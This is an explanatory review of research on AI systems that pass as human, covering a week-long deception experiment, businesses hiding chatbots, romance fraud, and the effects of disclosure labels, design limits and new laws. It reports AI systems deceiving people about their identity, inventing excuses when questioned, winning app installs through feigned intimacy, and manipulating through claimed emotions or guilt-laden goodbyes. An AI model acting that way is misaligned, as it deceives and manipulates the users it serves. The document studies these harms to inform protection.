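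At the end of the week, participants reported trusting the AI partner more. The difference was statistically significant for a combined trust score (p = 0.007) and clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). Participants also rated the AI partner as more reliable, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.076). They may therefore have felt closer to the AI partner without being equally sure that they could depend on it.

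On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) did so for the AI partner and about four (18%) for the human one. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. In an exact test for paired data, a difference of ten to four is significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI system's. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may have preferred the productivity tool.

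The human partners had six hours of training and did the job as part of their normal duties, so professional fraudsters might have done better. The AI partner seems to have been more attentive. Participants sent it 70–80% of all their messages, and several praised it for being positive and listening well.

Participants thought both partners were human, and one of them was, so seeming human can't easily explain why the AI partner did better. Its attention and constant availability are more likely reasons. The experiment also can't show how much the AI system gained by hiding what it was, because no participant knew it was a machine. A third group who knew would have shown whether people trust an equally attentive partner less when they know it is an AI system.

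Some participants briefly suspected the AI partner, usually because it knew so much. One wondered about it because "of how nice and caring his answers are", which resembles the emotional difference that Pagan and colleagues' software detected. When she asked, the AI gave an ordinary excuse about work, and she believed it. Nearly everyone who had doubts dropped them in a similar way.

After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI system, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew something all along. Hindsight may have made the clues look more obvious than they had been, but it can't by itself explain why so many participants chose correctly, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The participants must have had useful evidence, but during the week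 they had no reason to ask whether either partner was a machine, and neither do most fraud victims.

Installing an app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings. Participants were mostly university-educated, and they knew they were in a study, so an odd request may have seemed safe. The experiment shows that an AI system can pass as a friend for a week and get some people to do a small favor, but it does not measure how often such systems could defraud people.

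### Companies that keep quiet about their chatbots

A business may also let customers think that a chatbot is a person, without any plan to steal from them. In *The reputational and ethical consequences of deceptive chatbot use*, McGuire, De Cremer and colleagues (2023) explain that businesses are tempted to do this because chatbots are cheap and available at all hours, but customers cooperate less when they know they are dealing with one. Earlier research cited in the paper found that customers do not react this way when they believe they are talking to a person. Some companies have employees monitor a chatbot and step in when it gets stuck, which can leave customers thinking that a person was there throughout.

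McGuire and colleagues ran four experiments on the consequences of this concealment. Prospective customers thought a company less ethical if it did not disclose that it used a chatbot. Employees who had to help with the deception were more inclined to leave, and recruiters, including professionals, offered worse opportunities to candidates who had worked for such a company. These consequences depend on somebody finding out, so a company that expects to keep its secret has less reason to worry about them.

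None of the four experiments measured whether customers believed anything false about a product. A customer can be wrong about who is answering and still get the right delivery date, just as the salon employee in Google's Duplex demonstration got the booking right. Google has since withdrawn Duplex amid questions about its ethics and how well it worked (Albert, Housley and colleagues, 2025, *The Conversational Action Test*). Deception about who is answering becomes more harmful if the customer relies on the supposed person's judgment or promises, such as an assurance from "Emma" that she has personally checked the contract.

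People can also pass off AI text as their own in private messages. Molnar's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* describes a study in which more than 1,300 Americans evaluated messages such as an emailed apology. Participants judged messages more harshly when they knew AI had generated them, but most people do not suspect AI when nobody mentions it. A real person sends these messages, but the recipient is wrong about who wrote them and perhaps about how sincere the sender is.

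### What fraud totals leave out

Fraud statistics give little idea of how much fraud depends on machines passing as people. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts over four years, but that total includes fraud that involved no AI.

A separate count of "AI-assisted" fraud would still combine very different cases. All 34 insiders asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. They did not describe AI systems running relationships from start to finish, and part of the reason was that forced human labor was still cheaper. Their victims were usually dealing with a person who used AI. A fake celebrity video or a mass-produced phishing email would also count, though neither requires a chatbot to hold a human-like conversation.

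Official figures also depend on what victims report, and victims who never suspected they were dealing with a machine won't mention one. Others may blame AI for messages that a person wrote. Even a perfect record of which frauds used a chatbot would not show how many would have failed if the chatbot had sounded less human. That would require comparing similar attempts that differ in how human the chatbot sounds, and ordinary crime statistics don't provide such comparisons.

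### Mistaken identity is not anthropomorphism

The participant who thought her AI partner was a programmer who missed his parents was technically attributing human traits to a machine. But her only mistake was believing he was a person, since people do have families and feelings. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted privacy while talking to it, which is much closer to what psychologists mean by anthropomorphism.

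Proof that a correspondent is a machine immediately corrects the belief that it is human, whereas people who already know they are talking to a machine can go on treating it as a person. ELIZA's users still felt close to it after Weizenbaum had explained how little it understood. People who are prone to one of these mistakes may not be prone to the other. Someone who never treats machines as people could still fall for a fraudster's chatbot, because she doesn't know that it is a chatbot.

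Passing as human depends on human-like design. GPT-4.5 was twice as likely to fool judges when given a character to play. Human-like design therefore affects perceived humanness much more here than in experiments where people know they are talking to a chatbot. The fraud can also depend on the false identity. A victim who sends money so that a man she loves can visit her would have no reason to send it if she knew he did not exist.

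It is less clear whether people believe a partner's other claims more readily when they think the partner is human. Believing this made no significant difference in the experiment with GPT-5 and human advisers, or in Cheng and colleagues' work on flattery. It did increase closeness in Kleinert and colleagues' study, and closeness may matter more in a romantic relationship than in a quiz.

Fraud by systems that pass as human thus depends heavily on human-like design, but it does not require victims to have a tendency to anthropomorphize. Advice not to treat chatbots as people cannot help a victim who doesn't know she is talking to one. Anthropomorphism can still play a part later, because she may keep writing to her correspondent after learning that it is a chatbot. She is then attached to something she knows is a machine, like some users of companion apps.

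## What disclosure and design limits can do

Most proposals to protect users would either tell people that they are dealing with an AI system or make the system less human-like. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a 2023 report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, recommends both prominent, repeated reminders that a chatbot is not a person and limits on human-like avatars, emojis and first-person pronouns. Plainer design is meant to keep users from developing unwarranted trust in a system or affection for it. Labels correct false beliefs about who is speaking, but they often do little to change whether people believe what the system tells them.

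### Labels and belief

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in support of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the message's effect on support differed by only 0.11 points from its effect without a label. The margin of error was just under 2 points, so the experiment rules out the AI label reducing the message's effect by more than about a fifth.

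The human label did slightly better than the AI label, by 1.04 points, but the difference could easily be chance. Calling the AI model an "expert" may have made its label less off-putting than a plain one. The researchers also chose policies on which few people hold firm views.

Earlier results on disclosure were mixed, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research. In one experiment, people judged identical arguments to be less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI. In another, disclosure made the source seem less competent but did not affect whether people intended to use the advice. The results probably differ partly because the experiments asked different questions. A reader can rate an argument lower because it came from a machine and still be persuaded by it.

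Two experiments tested whether labeling an LLM as an AI or a human affects how well it persuades people to doubt a conspiracy theory they believe. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked about equally well whether the LLM was labeled as an AI or a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a difference with theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were arguing with a chatbot, and by about 13 points among those who believed they were arguing with a person, such as a journalist or a student. The same model wrote all the replies, with the same instructions.

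The true gap may be smaller. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, nearly a third of that group, and no such doubt could exclude anyone from the AI group. People who found the conversation unconvincing may also have been more likely to suspect a machine. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, the average drop across the whole group would have been about

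12.9 × 182 / (182 + 87) = 8.7 points,

which is only slightly more than in the AI group. The researchers did check that the excluded people had started out with similar beliefs, but this can't show how they responded to the conversation.

Participants saw the chatbot as less neutral when they knew it was an AI. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to help, since people might feel less judged by a machine. The researchers suggest that people have become warier of chatbots in recent years, especially about health. If so, their wariness didn't help them here, because the chatbot was arguing against a conspiracy theory and the label made them slower to give it up.

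### What a label can't correct

Suppose a user asks "Emma", an online pharmacy's assistant, whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and Emma wrongly says yes. A notice that Emma is an AI system corrects any belief that Emma is human, but it doesn't correct the wrong answer about the medicines. If Emma's concern made the user feel looked after, that feeling may also remain. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study knew from the start that they were talking to a model, but relationship-seeking models still made them sadder when the conversations ended.

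An AI label might make users more careful in general. But it appears on true and false answers alike, so at best it makes them more reluctant to accept any advice, without helping them tell good advice from bad. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found something similar in *Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated Are Distrusted, Even When True or Human-Made* (2023). The experiments on persuasion and conspiracy theories can't show whether labels lead people to reject more falsehoods, because the researchers used messages they had checked for errors or chatbots that argued against false beliefs.

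Public Citizen would also require persuasive systems to disclose their aims. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested such a disclosure in *Just the Facts* (2026), using conversations about conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard conversation and by 9.1 points when the researchers had warned participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, so a warning may still have a modest effect.

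Costello and colleagues compared seven changes with the standard conversation in that experiment, and only one clearly weakened its effect on belief. When they instructed the chatbot to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by just 3.8 points. A label may make so little difference because it leaves the facts and arguments in place. This is reassuring when the facts are real, but a deceptive chatbot can invent them.

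Telling users about a source's slant or track record may be more useful than telling them whether it is a human or an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), treatments about political bias made people rate an LLM as less persuasive, by up to 0.31 standard deviations, and trust AI chatbots slightly less. Feedback on accuracy did more in Jones and colleagues' experiments, where it taught people to distrust an adviser that was always wrong. However, a pharmacy is unlikely to display Emma's error rate.

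### When disclosure costs cooperation

Disclosure seems to matter more when people have to predict what their partner will do. Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* describes an experiment, published in 2019, in which pairs of players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Both do well if they keep cooperating, but either can gain in the short term by betrayal. An AI program that posed as a person was better than real people at getting its partners to cooperate. When it played openly as a bot, it got less cooperation than a person did, although its strategy would have left both players better off. Fifty rounds of play did not overcome the distrust, and neither did telling players that people do better if they treat the bot as human.

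Readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, but the value of an offer to cooperate depends on who makes it. This could explain why disclosure had a clear effect in the game and little or none on most of the persuasive messages. Romance fraud is more like the game, since victims send money because of who they think will receive it. Distrust was harmful in the experiment because the bot was a good partner, but the same distrust would protect people from a fraudster's chatbot.

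The researchers suggested asking the public for general consent to be deceived about a bot's identity, because asking before each conversation would give the bot away. This would keep the benefits of cooperation but remove the protection that disclosure provides. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who now talk to chatbots every day may be less reluctant to cooperate with one.

### Reminders during a conversation

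People can forget or overlook a single notice, which is the main argument for repeating it. The labeling experiments tested what people thought they were talking to, not whether repeated reminders help. Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *COMPANIONSIM*. They had an LLM write 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot, then asked people to read some and rate the chatbot. In some conversations, the chatbot mentioned that it was an AI system whenever this was relevant.

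In the first of two studies, with 628 Americans, these disclaimers made readers like the chatbot less and trust it less as a source of information, but did not significantly change how human it seemed. A reminder might therefore reduce trust by making a chatbot more tiresome, without making it seem much less human. Anthis and colleagues also cite earlier research in which standard disclaimers often had little effect in real use.

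Reminders that a chatbot isn't human could hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. Someone who writes to a chatbot at night because nobody else is awake may take "I can't feel anything for you" as a rejection and stop looking for help, or may call a friend instead. Nobody seems to have tested which reaction is more common among distressed users. A trial could randomly assign people to get no reminders, one at the start, or one every half hour. It could then measure their distress and how much false advice they accept. The trial would need a way to get help quickly to anyone in crisis.

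### Removing human-like features

Design limits have the advantage of not relying on users to notice or remember anything. Public Citizen lists features that companies could remove, including human voices and faces, expressions of emotion, personal stories and hesitations such as "um".

Invented experiences are the easiest human-like feature to do without. A chatbot that claims to have grown up by the sea is saying something false, so removing the claim prevents a deception regardless of the effect on trust. Developers might not lose much either. In both of Anthis and colleagues' studies, the second with 3,646 people in four countries, readers liked and trusted chatbots slightly less when they showed "companionship behaviors", such as expressing feelings or describing a personal history. Claims of a relationship with the user, such as calling someone "my darling" in the middle of an explanation,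 put readers off most consistently. But participants were reading strangers' conversations, and someone who has talked to the same chatbot for months may like being called "my darling".

Expressed feelings can also affect judgment directly. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot had significantly more influence when it said using its guess would make it happy than when it said its computer vision system had counted the beans. This was manipulation, though harmless, because the robot's happiness had no bearing on the number of beans.

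The case for limiting other human-like features is weaker. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, giving a financial adviser a human name made practically no difference to how human it seemed. First-person pronouns are harder to judge. Public Citizen objects to "I think" because it suggests that a chatbot has opinions, but the phrase also signals doubt, and an answer without it may sound more certain than it should.

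Even without any of these features, a fluent chatbot would still seem fairly human. Human-likeness is also hard to define. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Díaz, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 30 American technology workers in late 2023. The workers associated human-likeness with things as varied as ordinary conversation, jokes, apologies and misplaced commas. Most said they had little guidance, and one engineer doubted that anyone could write guidelines for human-like AI without first defining what being human means. Only four of the 30 worked on training models, but regulators would face the same difficulty, because a rule against "human-like" design would be vague unless it named particular features.

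Babel and colleagues divide systems into four levels and recommend level 1 for most uses. A level 1 system has human-like features but makes clear that it is a machine. A fitness coach or a children's tutor could speak as an "I" with aims of its own (level 2) if there were a strong reason for it. A system could claim emotions (level 3) only in extreme cases, such as talking someone out of suicide. Users would have to give explicit consent at every level, after a conversation about the risks.

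The levels are easy to apply because they depend on what a system claims about itself. A system can therefore move to a lower level by correcting its claim. A robot vacuum that says "I love to vacuum!" is at level 3, but it returns to level 1 if it adds that it was joking and can't love anything. However, a low level doesn't guarantee low influence, because people may respond to the claim and disregard the correction.

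### What plainer chatbots would cost

The simplest argument for human-like design is that it makes software easier to use. A content manager in Díaz and colleagues' focus groups liked going back and forth with a chatbot to revise a text in small steps, as she would with a colleague. She also found errors harder to detect when the answers sounded like a person's. Companies could probably keep most of this convenience without having chatbots claim emotions, since the workers in the focus groups mainly valued asking for things in ordinary language.

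Plain design may have greater drawbacks in teaching, coaching and companionship. Babel and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether a robot can be an effective tutor or companion if it is open about its lack of agency. Even Public Citizen, as an example of the power of human-like design, quotes a user who told Wysa, a mental health chatbot, "You're the only person that helps me and listens to my problems". A defender of such design could reply that the user had found help she was not getting elsewhere. Her gratitude doesn't show that the chatbot improved her health, though, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking model produced no detectable health benefit.

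People may also be willing to seek help from a chatbot because it isn't human. Ballot and colleagues cite research on mental health and alcohol counseling in which users could discuss stigmatized subjects with a chatbot without fearing for their reputation. A label saying that the chatbot isn't human might make these conversations easier. Users who want to believe that someone cares about them would lose the most from disclosure, but a manipulative company could also exploit them most easily.

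A plainer manner could also reduce the influence of good advice. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, warmth seemed to make people more willing to accept right answers as well as wrong ones, so removing it might make them less willing to accept either. It would not necessarily make the answers less accurate, since models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold were mostly about as accurate as the originals or more accurate. The right balance may also vary by country, because a human-like style raised reported trust in Brazil but lowered it in Japan.

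Changing a system that people already use can also distress them. In February 2023 Replika disabled intimate conversations with its chatbots. According to Public Citizen, users grieved over the change although they knew that their partners were artificial, and a Replika forum posted links to a suicide hotline. The company eventually restored the old version for existing customers. Limits on human-like design may therefore do less harm if companies introduce them gradually or before people become attached.

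### What the law requires

Lawmakers have adopted both disclosure rules and design limits. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques, has applied since February 2025, and Article 50, which requires disclosure, has applied since August 2026. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. China's rules on human-like AI interaction followed on July 15, 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*. The table includes two duties from the draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025.

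| Duty | Where and when it applies | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with an AI system | EU, unless this is obvious; California, if a reasonable person could be misled | Labels correct beliefs about identity but often change little else |
| Remind users during long sessions | California, every three hours for users known to be minors; Chinese draft, after two hours | Readers trusted chatbots with disclaimers less; no direct test of reminders |
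| Avoid manipulative or deceptive techniques | EU, if they materially distort a decision and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm | Assistants with hidden incentives led people to more harmful choices |
| Let users leave easily | Chinese draft, for emotional companions | Manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people talking |

The rule on leaving has the most direct experimental support, although the harm in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment was at most an extra minute and a half of conversation. The case for the reminders is weaker. Relationship-seeking models increased attachment among Kirk and colleagues' participants, who talked to a model for only five to ten minutes a day. A teenager who talked that briefly would never reach the three hours after which California requires a reminder. SB 243 also requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts,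 which may protect distressed users more than a reminder would.

Babel and colleagues think a chatbot that claims to have emotions may already violate Article 5. That seems doubtful for a chatbot that merely says it missed the user, because the ban requires a distorted decision and a likelihood of significant harm. Proving a violation would take evidence of what users did and how it harmed them, which most experiments on human-like design don't provide.

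Disclosure would probably help most against fraudsters who pass chatbots off as people. But disclosure laws mainly affect companies willing to obey them, and a romance fraudster has no reason to label his chatbot. A messaging platform could try to identify chatbot accounts itself, but it would risk flagging many real people.
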